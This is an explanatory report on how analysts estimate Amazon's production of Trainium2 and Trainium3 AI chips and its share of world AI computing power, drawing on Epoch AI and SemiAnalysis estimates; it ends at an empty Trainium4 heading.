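# How many custom AI chips Amazon, Meta and Microsoft produce

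## How custom AI chips are made and counted

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each design their own AI chips. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power and sells its chips, known as GPUs, to many buyers. A custom chip is one that a cloud or internet company designs mainly for its own data centres. Google's TPU is the leading example. Amazon has two lines, Trainium and Inferentia. It launched Trainium2 in late 2024, largely for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025. Meta's line is MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), and Microsoft's is Maia.

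None of the three companies publishes regular production figures, so outsiders must estimate them. The research group Epoch AI maintains detailed public estimates of Amazon's production. It leaves Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia chips out of its dataset because it believes their share of the world's computing power is small.

A company that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the widely used H100, for $100 billion, or an average of $25,000 each. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, according to Epoch AI. A Trainium2's rated speed is about two-thirds of an H100's, so matching one H100 costs Amazon roughly $6,000 in chips. This comparison somewhat favors Amazon, because the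 $4,000 probably excludes the salaries of the people who design the chip and write its software. But Epoch AI also finds that, in the wider market, Nvidia's GPUs give less performance per dollar than some custom chips because of Nvidia's margin.

A company that designs its own chips is still affected by the general chip shortage, because it needs the same manufacturer and scarce memory as everyone else.

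### From design to data centre

Annapurna Labs, a chip company that Amazon bought, designs the Trainium chips. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The finished design is a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout in detail.

Amazon, Google and Meta all use design partners for part of the work. A design partner turns a company's architecture into a layout that a factory can make, and it may also manage production. Broadcom handles the physical design of Google's TPU, places the manufacturing orders and sells the finished chips to Google. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's gross margin on these sales at around 60%, so Google pays about $2,500 for a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce. Broadcom also works with Meta on MTIA. Amazon does more of the work itself, and its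 partners Marvell and Alchip reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU.

The layout files then go to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC builds the circuits on silicon wafers, discs about 30 centimetres across, and each wafer yields dozens of usable pieces, called dies. The dies need fast memory beside them to work. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC joins the dies and memory into a single package through a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS).

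Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before shipment. Both figures are approximations across several designers. After packaging and testing, the chip goes onto a circuit board and into a server, which technicians install in a data centre and connect to power, cooling and the network. A chip can wait a long time at this last stage if the site has no electricity for it.

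People count chips at different points along this path. Analysts often count a chip as "produced" when it goes through packaging. A "shipped" chip has left the supplier. Amazon uses "landed" for chips that have arrived, which may or may not be running yet. An "online" chip is running.

These stages are weeks or months apart, which matters when output grows quickly. If the total number of a certain chip grows 2.5-fold a year and each chip ships eight weeks after entering packaging, the number that have entered packaging by a given day is about 15% higher than the number that have shipped. Two analysts could therefore report different totals for the end of 2025 and both be correct. The lag also means that some chips produced in one year are delivered in the next. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that two-thirds of the packaging work for chips that ship in one quarter happens in the quarter before.

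### The evidence and its errors

Company statements are the most direct evidence, but they are rare, and companies choose when to make them. The best example for these three companies is Amazon's disclosure in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had landed. The usual difficulty is working out exactly what the number refers to. In 2025 Huang spoke of 6 million GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two, so Epoch AI reads the figure as 3 million chips. Mistaking dies for chips doubles the count. Uncertainty about the date, or about whether the chips are running or only delivered, usually has a smaller effect.

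Large data centres are hard to hide, so analysts can use them to check what companies say. Epoch AI combines satellite imagery with company statements to estimate how many chips a site holds. Its 80% interval for a single site typically runs from two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Counting the chips at observed sites gives only a minimum for the whole fleet, so to get a total, an analyst has to guess what share of the chips is at those sites. If they hold a million chips and the share is between 50% and 80%, the total is between 1.25 and 2 million. In January 2026, Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning to produce a Trainium2 estimate about 1.8 times the number Amazon gave a month later.

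To forecast chip production from packaging orders, analysts find out or estimate how many CoWoS wafers a company has booked at TSMC, multiply by the number of packages that fit on a wafer, and subtract those that fail. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so even the total is an estimate. Epoch AI uses industry reports that put it at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 13,000–16,000 two years earlier. These forecasts are often the only numbers for a chip that has just entered production. But they can be most of a year old when they are used, and a customer may have changed its orders since. They also run ahead of deliveries, because they count chips at the packaging stage.

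The remaining approach is to divide revenue by price. It works well for Nvidia, which reports its AI computing revenue every quarter and gives considerable detail about which products brought it in. Journalists and analysts report the prices. Epoch AI's model of this kind estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips outside China through October 2025, 8% above Huang's figure of 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, 15% below his figure of 3 million.

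Google's TPUs are harder to count, but Google buys them from Broadcom, so there is still a sale to work from. Epoch AI has to estimate how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from Google and what Google pays per chip. It estimates the price of the seventh-generation TPU, the newest in its model, at $9,800 to $14,700. Broadcom's revenue is also becoming harder to divide as it gains customers. In September 2026 its chief executive, Hock Tan, described growing shipments for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

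The method mostly fails for Trainium because Amazon mainly rents the chips out or uses them itself. Chips used internally bring in no separate revenue, and since rented chips bring in revenue by the hour for years, rental income depends on the total stock, how much of it customers are using, and the hourly price. The number of new chips can't be worked out from that income. Amazon said its Trainium2 revenue grew 150% from one quarter to the next in the third quarter of 2025, but in Epoch AI's rough timeline, the stock of delivered Trainium2 chips less than doubled over the whole second half of that year, from about 750,000 to 1.4 million. Most of the revenue growth may have come from Amazon putting chips it had received earlier into service. Marvell's and Alchip's accounts help less than Broadcom's because their part in the business seems to be much smaller.

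### Converting chips into computing power

A count of chips can mislead even when it is accurate, because chips differ so much in power. To compare them, Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database applies this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak dense 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

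"8-bit" refers to a compact number format that AI companies now use widely. "Dense" means the chip carries out every multiplication. Manufacturers sometimes advertise a higher speed that depends on skipping multiplications by zero.

Epoch AI counts each Trainium2 as 0.674 H100e, so 125,000 of them equal 84,250 H100e. It takes about one and a half Trainium2 chips to equal one H100, and about five of Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, 250,000 of which come to 48,000 H100e. A single seventh-generation TPU from Google counts as 2.3 H100e. A company that replaces old chips with new ones can therefore make fewer chips and still add more computing power.

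The measure uses chips' stated specifications, and real performance can be quite different. It leaves out how much memory a chip has, how fast data moves in and out of that memory, how well chips communicate with one another, how reliable the software is, and how heavily the chips are used. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. It is less reliable for inference (running finished models), which often depends more on memory.

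This has become a practical problem as more computing goes to AI agents. Jason Li proposed an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, in a November 2026 report on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. In a comparison that appears in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6-fold. The newest chips are evidently better at running agents than their H100e figures suggest.

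### World totals

The designers that Epoch AI tracks had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, over 10 million of them in that year. The number of physical chips also happens to be about 20 million, so the two figures are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier total of just over 15 million H100e in January 2026. Its data for Nvidia and Google stopped around the start of November 2025, and it used a Trainium2 count that later proved too high.

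Epoch AI's figure of 20 million counts chips delivered, including any that are not online or have since been retired. It excludes MTIA, Maia and various smaller families. Epoch AI thinks these together probably make up less than 10% of the world's stock, which would put the true total at no more than about 22 million.

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the computing power in the stock at the end of 2025, but only about half of the chips. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic that uses the same H100e measure, shows what each designer shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The percentages below are shares of the five designers' combined total of about 4.5 million H100e.

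| Designer | H100e shipped, Q4 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The computing power that chip designers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI reports that it grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers. Growth may have slowed further since, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

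Totals for 2026 are less certain because Epoch AI's sales estimates for quarters after the end of 2025 were incomplete when it analyzed chip performance per dollar. If quarterly additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million H100e, the first half of 2026 added about 13 million, bringing the stock to around 33 million, and the third quarter would have added another 9 million. Applying the 2.6-fold annual growth that Li found to a stock of roughly 12 million in mid-2025 gives about 31 million for mid-2026.

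Broadcom's shipments offer a partial check on the extrapolated 9 million H100e for the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs that quarter, or 2 million H100e. That would be about 22% of that total, almost exactly Google's share at the end of 2025.

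## Amazon's Trainium2 and Project Rainier, to early 2026

Amazon had received about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Anthropic was using most of them, and about half were probably at a single campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon disclosed the total only in February 2026, more than a year after the chip's launch. Until then, outsiders had to estimate it from what Amazon said about Project Rainier, the group of very large data centres it built for Anthropic.

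### From launch to 1.4 million chips

Amazon announced Project Rainier in December 2024, around the time it launched Trainium2. Amazon and Anthropic spoke at the time of "hundreds of thousands" of chips, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported in *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (2025) that by September 2025 three Amazon campuses for Anthropic were in the last stages of construction. The campuses had room for more than 1.3 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the analysts expected the largest to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips. They doubted that the sites were earning much yet. Chip production had surged since the start of the year, but finished racks lagged behind, and too many systems were failing during assembly, a common problem with new hardware.

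At the end of October, Amazon announced that Rainier was fully operational with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. News outlets disagreed about what a further target of 1 million chips by the end of the year covered. SiliconANGLE (2025) took it as the number of chips at the Indiana campus, which then had seven buildings. The Next Platform similarly understood Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to be planning to double Rainier itself. But Amazon wrote in its announcement that Claude would be on more than 1 million chips, for training and inference. Those chips could be anywhere in Amazon's cloud. Reuters also reported the target as the number of chips Anthropic would use.

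Amazon's later statements fit its own wording better. In a summary at the top of the October announcement, evidently revised since, Amazon says Claude is "now on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips". But it still put Rainier at "500,000+" chips in February 2026 and at "nearly half a million" that April, when it announced a further investment in Anthropic.

It may have been repeating an old number. Epoch AI, which tracks computing power at large data centres, puts New Carlisle at 300,000 H100e in October 2025, 470,000 in late December and 690,000 by 23 March 2026. In its data centre figures, Epoch AI counts a Trainium2 as 0.656 H100e, slightly less than the 0.674 in its sales data. If every chip at New Carlisle was a Trainium2, the campus had about 460,000 chips in October, which agrees well with Amazon's announcement, and about 1.05 million in March. So the campus probably reached a million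 chips, but around three months after the date SiliconANGLE reported.

In December 2025, two executives said that Amazon had passed a million chips overall. Jassy wrote that over a million Trainium2 chips were in production, according to Benzinga's *Amazon's AI Chip Trainium2 Hits Multi-Billion Dollar Revenue Run Rate* (2025). "In production" could mean that factories had made the chips or that customers were running work on them. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said AWS had deployed more than 1 million Trainium processors, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck*. His number may include first-generation Trainium chips.

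Amazon (2026) gave the first precise total two months later, writing in its results of 5 February that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". In April, Anthropic said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips. That is at least 71% of the 1.4 million, although Amazon had probably received more by then, which would make Anthropic's share lower.

### Estimating the total from Project Rainier

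Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate the total without disclosure from Amazon, starting from the chips at two sites at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that there were about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle (90% interval 500,000 to 1 million) and about 320,000 at a campus in Madison, Mississippi (190,000 to 540,000), or about 1,034,000 in all.

Anthropic also had Trainium2 chips elsewhere, and Amazon had other uses for the chip, so the calculation needs two more numbers:

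total Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

Epoch AI assumes that 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at Rainier. The upper limit comes from a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before most of Rainier opened, was about 15% of what it would be by year-end.

Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips is 60% to 90%, which it calls a rough guess. Some evidence supports a high share. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Anthropic to be the only large outside user of the chip, and to need considerably more of it than Amazon did for its own services, such as the Alexa assistant and Bedrock, through which AWS customers use AI models. Trainium2 revenue also jumped just as Rainier was coming online.

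With the midpoint of each range, the calculation is:

1,034,000 ÷ (0.775 × 0.75) ≈ 1.8 million

Epoch AI runs the model on the full ranges and gets a median of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Much of the interval's width comes from uncertainty in the two shares. The same 1,034,000 chips imply a total of 1.35 million if both shares are at the top of their ranges, and 2.46 million if both are at the bottom.

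Epoch AI's first published estimate, in January 2026, was 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It lowered this to 1.4 million on 23 March, according to its *Changelog* (2026), because it chose to rely on Amazon's disclosure instead of inferences from Rainier. The correction reduced the world total by about 740,000 H100e. Epoch AI keeps the Rainier model only to illustrate what the other evidence implies.

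The first estimate may have been so high because Epoch AI underestimated how much Amazon concentrated its chips at Rainier. If Amazon had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips and Epoch AI's site counts are right, Rainier held about 74% of them, compared with 58% at the model's midpoints. A share of 74% is within Epoch AI's ranges, but only near the top. Even if Rainier had 85% of Anthropic's chips, Anthropic would need to have had 87% of all Trainium2 chips for Rainier's share to reach 74%.

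The site counts could also be too high. New Carlisle, Indiana, is the only site where Amazon has officially confirmed using Trainium2. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cited at least one industry analyst as saying that the Madison, Mississippi, site uses Trainium and serves Anthropic. Epoch AI thought Anthropic was likely the only user there, though this was less obvious than for New Carlisle. If Madison had no Trainium2 chips, the midpoints would add up to 1.23 million, somewhat below Amazon's number.

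Electricity provides another check. Epoch AI estimates that each Trainium2 needs about 871 watts, including its share of the surrounding computing equipment, so 1.4 million would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. OpenAI, in a memo for its investors, put Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If half of that was Trainium2, Anthropic had roughly 800,000 of the chips, or about 58% of the 1.4 million. Amazon expected Claude to be using a million by then, which would take 62% of Anthropic's reported capacity, within the 35% to 70% that Epoch AI considers plausible. The power figures are too rough to show which number is right, especially since the figure for Anthropic's capacity is a competitor's estimate.

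### What "1.4 million landed" leaves open

Jassy told analysts that Amazon had landed "over 1.4 million" Trainium2 chips, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Epoch AI infers that the total was below 1.5 million, since Amazon would otherwise have given the higher figure.

The date of the chip count is less clear. Amazon published it with results for the quarter that ended on 31 December, but listed it among the business highlights, outside the quarterly financial figures. Epoch AI therefore thinks it was the total as of the announcement on 5 February. Epoch AI estimates that about 650,000 chips arrived in the second half of 2025, or around 3,500 a day. At that rate, 127,000 would have arrived between the end of the year and the announcement, so the total on 31 December would have been about 1.27 million.

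The estimate could also be too low, depending on what Amazon meant by "landed". Amazon said in the same sentence that Trainium2 was fully subscribed, which suggests that customers were already using the landed chips. If 1.4 million chips were running, Amazon had received more than that, because others were still waiting to be installed. A month's backlog would add about 100,000. The two effects roughly cancel out, so Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate of deliveries by the end of 2025, with a possible error of about 10%.

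### When the chips arrived, and what they cost

To build a rough timeline for the 1.4 million chips, Epoch AI measured the bars in a SemiAnalysis chart of Trainium production. The chart shows about four times as many Trainium2 chips in 2025 as in 2024, so about a fifth of the two-year total dates from 2024. The first half of 2025 accounts for 40% to 45% of that year's production. Epoch AI treats this as steady growth of 11% to 22% a quarter, because deliveries are probably smoother than production.

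| Period | Trainium2 delivered | Total to date |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 450,000 | 750,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 650,000 | 1,400,000 |

The middle row is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own work on data centres, which estimates that about 750,000 Trainium2 chips were already online at New Carlisle and Madison by mid-2025. If both were right, those two sites would have had every chip delivered by then, leaving none for Bedrock, Amazon's other customers or the capacity Anthropic had before Rainier opened, and no time for installation. SemiAnalysis was still reporting assembly problems in September.

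The buildings may have been ready before the chips were installed. Satellite images can show a finished building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the racks inside are full. If the buildings were ready before the chips in June, the same could have happened in December, which would help explain why the Rainier model's total was too high.

An older forecast supports the timeline. According to Epoch AI, Morgan Stanley predicted in February 2025 that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, and the timeline also has 1.1 million delivered in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Morgan Stanley counted chips at packaging, weeks before delivery. If deliveries kept rising into early 2026, roughly 100,000 more chips should have been packaged in 2025 than were delivered, which is still a small difference for a forecast made so early in the year.

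SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip cost Amazon about $4,000, which would put the total for all 1.4 million chips at about $5.6 billion. Epoch AI finds the unit cost plausible, partly because Nvidia's B200, a more complex chip with twice the memory, probably costs about $6,000 to produce.

Trainium2 chips are a small part of what Amazon spends. Amazon spent $131.8 billion on property and equipment in 2025, and the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips delivered that year would have cost $4.4 billion, or about 3% of that. Servers, networks, buildings and power equipment cost far more. The Next Platform guesses that a data centre with chips like Trainium costs $37 billion per gigawatt. On that guess, the 1.2 gigawatts needed for all of Amazon's Trainium2 cost about $44 billion, including the chips, which were an eighth of the total. Amazon's capital spending is therefore of little use for estimating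 how many chips it bought.

### Older chips and Amazon's share of the world total

Amazon was also still receiving first-generation Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, with estimates ranging from about 200,000 to about 1 million. The lower estimate is Epoch AI's. A SemiAnalysis chart shows 2024 production of these chips at about 14% of total Trainium2 production in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI applies that percentage to its Trainium2 total of 1.4 million. The higher estimate comes from the research firm Omdia's figure of 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips of all kinds deployed by Amazon in 2024, minus 300,000 Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI does not know how Omdia divided its total, which may have included many more than 300,000 Trainium2 chips.

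The low estimate fits better with a projection by TrendForce, a market research firm. In *AWS's Trainium3 Reportedly Draws Interest from Large, Mid-Sized Clients, Ramping Early ’26*, from late 2025, TrendForce expected AWS's shipments of custom chips to more than double that year. If Amazon received 200,000 older chips in 2024, the low estimate, its total that year was 500,000, and the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips it received in 2025 were 2.2 times that. If it received 1 million, the high estimate, its 2024 total was 1.3 million, and shipments would have fallen in 2025 unless Amazon was still buying many older chips. But according to SemiAnalysis, production of first-generation Trainium peaked in mid-2024 and then declined.

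In computing power the disagreement matters much less, because it takes about three and a half of the older chips to equal one Trainium2.

| Chips delivered in 2024 and 2025 | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 1,400,000 | 944,000 |
| Trainium1 and Inferentia, low estimate | 200,000 | 38,000 |
| Trainium1 and Inferentia, high estimate | 1,000,000 | 192,000 |

Amazon's total is 982,000 H100e with the low estimate and 1,136,000 with the high one, about 16% more. The world stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e, so Amazon's own chips made up 4.9% to 5.7% of it. A 10% error in the Trainium2 count would move either percentage by about half a point. Amazon's chips made up a larger share by number, 8% to 12%, because they are less powerful than average.

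These percentages may understate how useful Trainium2 is for work that depends on memory. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, the Nvidia GB200 has nearly four times the arithmetic speed of a Trainium2 but less than three times the memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory). They think this is a large part of why Anthropic, whose training methods rely heavily on memory bandwidth, chose Trainium2.

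The number of older chips matters more for estimating how Amazon's share of the world's AI computing power changed during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total stock tripled that year. If Amazon had 200,000 older chips, its stock quadrupled and its share rose from about 3.6% to 4.9%. If it had a million, its share stayed at just under 6%.

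## Amazon's production in 2026 and the move to Trainium3

Amazon will probably receive about 1.25 million Trainium chips in 2026, slightly more than the 1.1 million it received in 2025. The chips' total computing power is growing faster than their number, because Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, has nearly twice the rated speed of Trainium2. Amazon has not published a count of either chip for the year. Epoch AI is less confident about Trainium than about any other designer's chips, and as of July 2026 its methodology included no count of Trainium3. The estimate is therefore based mainly on what Amazon's executives have said about all the AI chips the company installs, including Nvidia's.

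### 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months

Amazon (2026) reported in its 29 April results that it had received over 2.1 million AI chips in the previous year, and that most of them were Trainium. So at least 1.05 million Trainium chips arrived between about May 2025 and April 2026.

Most of the chips arrived in 2025. In Epoch AI's rough timeline, Amazon received 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of that year, and the timeline's figure for the first half implies about 160,000 in May and June. That leaves at least 240,000 for the first four months of 2026, or 2,000 a day.

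Amazon gave no upper limit for Trainium's share of the 2.1 million chips, but it would probably have said so if the share had been two-thirds. That would be 1.4 million chips, which would mean about 5,000 a day in early 2026. The late-2025 pace of around 3,500 a day lies between these limits. If that pace continued, Trainium's share was about 58%.

Amazon has apparently not updated the count. Its July results (Amazon, 2026) did not include one, and Jassy did not give one on the call with analysts that day, according to VectorShift's transcript.

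### One accelerator every 14 seconds

On the next call, in October, Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). A year has 31.5 million seconds, so this is about 2.25 million chips a year, or 6,200 a day. Rounding alone could put the annual figure anywhere from 2.17 to 2.34 million.

This is hardly faster than before. The 2.1 million chips added in the year to April average one every 15 seconds. Yet Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), about 70% more than in 2025. Spending can grow much faster than the number of chips because newer chips cost more and need more power, memory prices have risen, and Amazon starts paying for a data centre about two years before it can install servers there.

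To estimate Trainium's part of the 2.25 million, one has to subtract Nvidia's. In December, Garman said AWS planned to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. If AWS spreads them evenly, that is 1 million a year:

2.25 million − 1 million = 1.25 million Trainium chips a year

This is more a plausibility check than a measurement. Jassy was describing the pace in autumn 2026, and Garman a plan for 2027 and 2028. If AWS was installing only 800,000 Nvidia GPUs a year in 2026, the remainder rises to 1.45 million. Garman may also have counted dies, as Huang did for Blackwell, while Jassy counted whole chips, in which case the remainder would be 1.75 million.

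Still, the result agrees with the April disclosure. If Trainium still made up more than half of the 2.25 million AWS installed, it accounted for at least 1.13 million. And 1.25 million a year is about 3,400 a day, almost the same rate as Epoch AI's timeline implies for late 2025. A range of 1 to 1.5 million for 2026 seems reasonable. Adding the midpoint to the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips Amazon already had would give it about 2.65 million Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips by the end of the year.

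### What Trainium3 adds

A flat chip count would be unsurprising in a year when Amazon was switching to Trainium3. Jassy told analysts in October 2025 that full-scale production of Trainium3 would ramp up in early 2026, according to TrendForce. He confirmed in his 2026 letter to shareholders that the chip had started shipping at the start of the year and was nearly fully subscribed.

Large volumes seem to have come later. In March, TrendForce (2026) cited industry sources who expected AWS's next chip to ramp up in the second half. In June, DIGITIMES reported in *AWS Trainium 3 ramp set to boost Taiwan suppliers* that server shipments would grow in the second half and might keep growing into early 2027. Manufacturing may have contributed to the delay. Trainium3 uses N3P, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) found in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* that defects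 on N3P were falling more slowly than expected. Some chip designers were revising their designs to get more working chips from each wafer, and others were waiting for the process to improve.

Amazon's largest Trainium3 system has 144 chips and performs about 362 petaflops (362 thousand trillion operations per second) in 8-bit formats, according to Digital Applied (2026). That is 2.51 petaflops per chip. An H100 is rated at 1.98 petaflops, so each Trainium3 counts as about 1.27 H100e, compared with 0.674 for a Trainium2. Patel and colleagues describe the 8-bit speed as double that of Trainium2, which would give about 1.35 H100e.

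The table shows how much computing power 1.25 million chips would add in 2026, depending on how many were Trainium3. The 1.1 million Trainium2 chips from 2025 added 741,000 H100e.

| Trainium3's share of 2026 deliveries | H100e added | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 843,000 | +14% |
| A quarter | 1,029,000 | +39% |
| Half | 1,215,000 | +64% |
| Three-quarters | 1,401,000 | +89% |

A Trainium3 share of between a quarter and a half of 2026 deliveries fits the reported schedule best. Anthropic still expected a lot of new Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter, so Trainium3 could have reached half only if it made up nearly all deliveries from the summer on.

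The H100e figures overstate Trainium3's performance for some kinds of work. According to Patel and colleagues, it runs at the same speed as Trainium2 in the more precise 16-bit and 32-bit formats, so customers who train models in 16-bit numbers gain no arithmetic speed from the new chip. Its memory improved by less than its 8-bit speed. Each chip has 144 gigabytes, 50% more than a Trainium2, and can read it about 70% faster. Amazon got much of that gain in reading speed by buying faster memory from SK Hynix and Micron instead of Samsung's.

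### Anthropic's gigawatt

In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years in return for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. The contract covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, as well as Amazon's general-purpose processors. It includes "nearly 1GW total" of Trainium2 and Trainium3 that was to come online by the end of 2026.

To turn a gigawatt into chips, one needs the power that each chip uses. For Trainium2, Epoch AI's estimate is 871 watts. For Trainium3, the best available route is a promise that TrendForce cites from CNBC, of twice the performance of Trainium2 with 50% greater energy efficiency. If efficiency means performance per watt, a Trainium3 needs a third more power than a Trainium2 (2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33), or about 1,160 watts. Assuming that cooling and electrical losses add another 15%, the results are:

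- Trainium2: 1 gigawatt ÷ 1,000 watts ≈ 1 million chips
- Trainium3: 1 gigawatt ÷ 1,335 watts ≈ 750,000 chips

If the gigawatt covers only the computing equipment, and not the cooling, both numbers are 15% higher.

The gigawatt probably does not include capacity Anthropic already had, though the company's wording leaves some doubt. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips, which need at least 0.87 gigawatts by Epoch AI's estimate. If the gigawatt included these, there would be room for only about 110,000 Trainium3 chips, and fewer once cooling was included. But Anthropic expected "significant" Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter and "scaled" Trainium3 capacity later in the year. It also describes the full 5 gigawatts as new elsewhere in the same announcement.

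If the gigawatt was all new, Anthropic was due to get 750,000 to 1 million more chips in 2026. That would be 60% to 80% of an annual output of 1.25 million, close to the 60% to 90% that Epoch AI assumes for Anthropic's share of Trainium2. The remaining 250,000 to 500,000 would go to Bedrock, which runs most of its work on Trainium, and to other customers such as Uber. The comparison is rough because some of the chips that came online in 2026 had probably arrived in 2025, and because Amazon may have delivered a different number than it promised.

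### Why revenue does not give a count

Amazon has given more detail about its chip revenue than about its chips. It put the annual run rate of its chip business (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $20 billion in April and over $25 billion in July. In December, the Chinese financial news report *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (金融界, 2026) still gave the figure as more than $25 billion.

The run rate covers Trainium, Graviton (a general-purpose processor) and Nitro (a family of chips that handle networking and security in AWS servers). Amazon does not report revenue for each separately. Graviton's share could be large, as 98% of AWS's thousand biggest computing customers use it.

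Because Amazon mostly rents out its chips, the revenue reflects all the chips in service. If Trainium brings in 40% to 80% of $25 billion, and a rented chip earns $5,000 to $10,000 a year, there could be between 1 million and 4 million chips in service. These inputs are illustrative, but Amazon has published nothing that would narrow them much.

Jassy wrote in his April letter that Amazon's chip business would have a run rate of about $50 billion if it were a separate company selling the year's output to AWS and others. Digital Applied points out that this is a hypothetical valuation at assumed market prices. The figure also includes Graviton and Nitro. If half of the $50 billion were Trainium, a sale price of $20,000 per chip would mean Amazon was making 1.25 million a year, and a price of $10,000 would mean 2.5 million. Amazon also reported more than $225 billion in Trainium commitments,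 according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, but these are for capacity that customers will use over many years.

### Annapurna, Alchip and Marvell

The suppliers' sales are no better a guide, because Amazon divides the work among them. Marvell did much of the design for Trainium2, but Patel and colleagues report that it took far too long and had trouble with the interposer, the layer that connects the dies to their memory. Alchip, a Taiwanese design firm, had to step in. The two firms then competed for Trainium3, and Alchip won. Marvell had proposed putting the chip's external connections on a separate piece of silicon, but Amazon kept them on the same die as the processor.

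Annapurna Labs designs the logic of Trainium3 and licenses some of the connection circuitry from Synopsys, another chip-design company. Alchip turns the logic into a physical layout and designs the package. The chip has two versions, each with its own set of masks, the stencils TSMC uses to print circuits onto silicon. Alchip owns the masks for the version code-named Anita and buys the components for it from TSMC. Annapurna owns the masks for the other version, Mariana, and buys the components for it directly. Patel and colleagues expected most of the chips to be Mariana.

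Alchip did a similar amount of design work on both but earns less from Mariana, because it does not buy and resell the components. Amazon also pushes its suppliers hard on price, which is why its partners make so much less from Trainium than Broadcom makes from Google's TPU.

Alchip's revenue can also change when Trainium production does not. If Amazon moved 100,000 chips from Anita to Mariana, Alchip's sales would fall even though Amazon received just as many chips. An analyst who knew Alchip's price could estimate the number of Anita chips from its sales, but those are the smaller part of the total. Marvell's reporting is even less specific. According to TrendForce, Marvell said in June 2025 that custom chips made up over 25% of its data-centre revenue in a recent quarter, but that figure includes every custom chip it works on.

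### Trainium4 and sales to other companies

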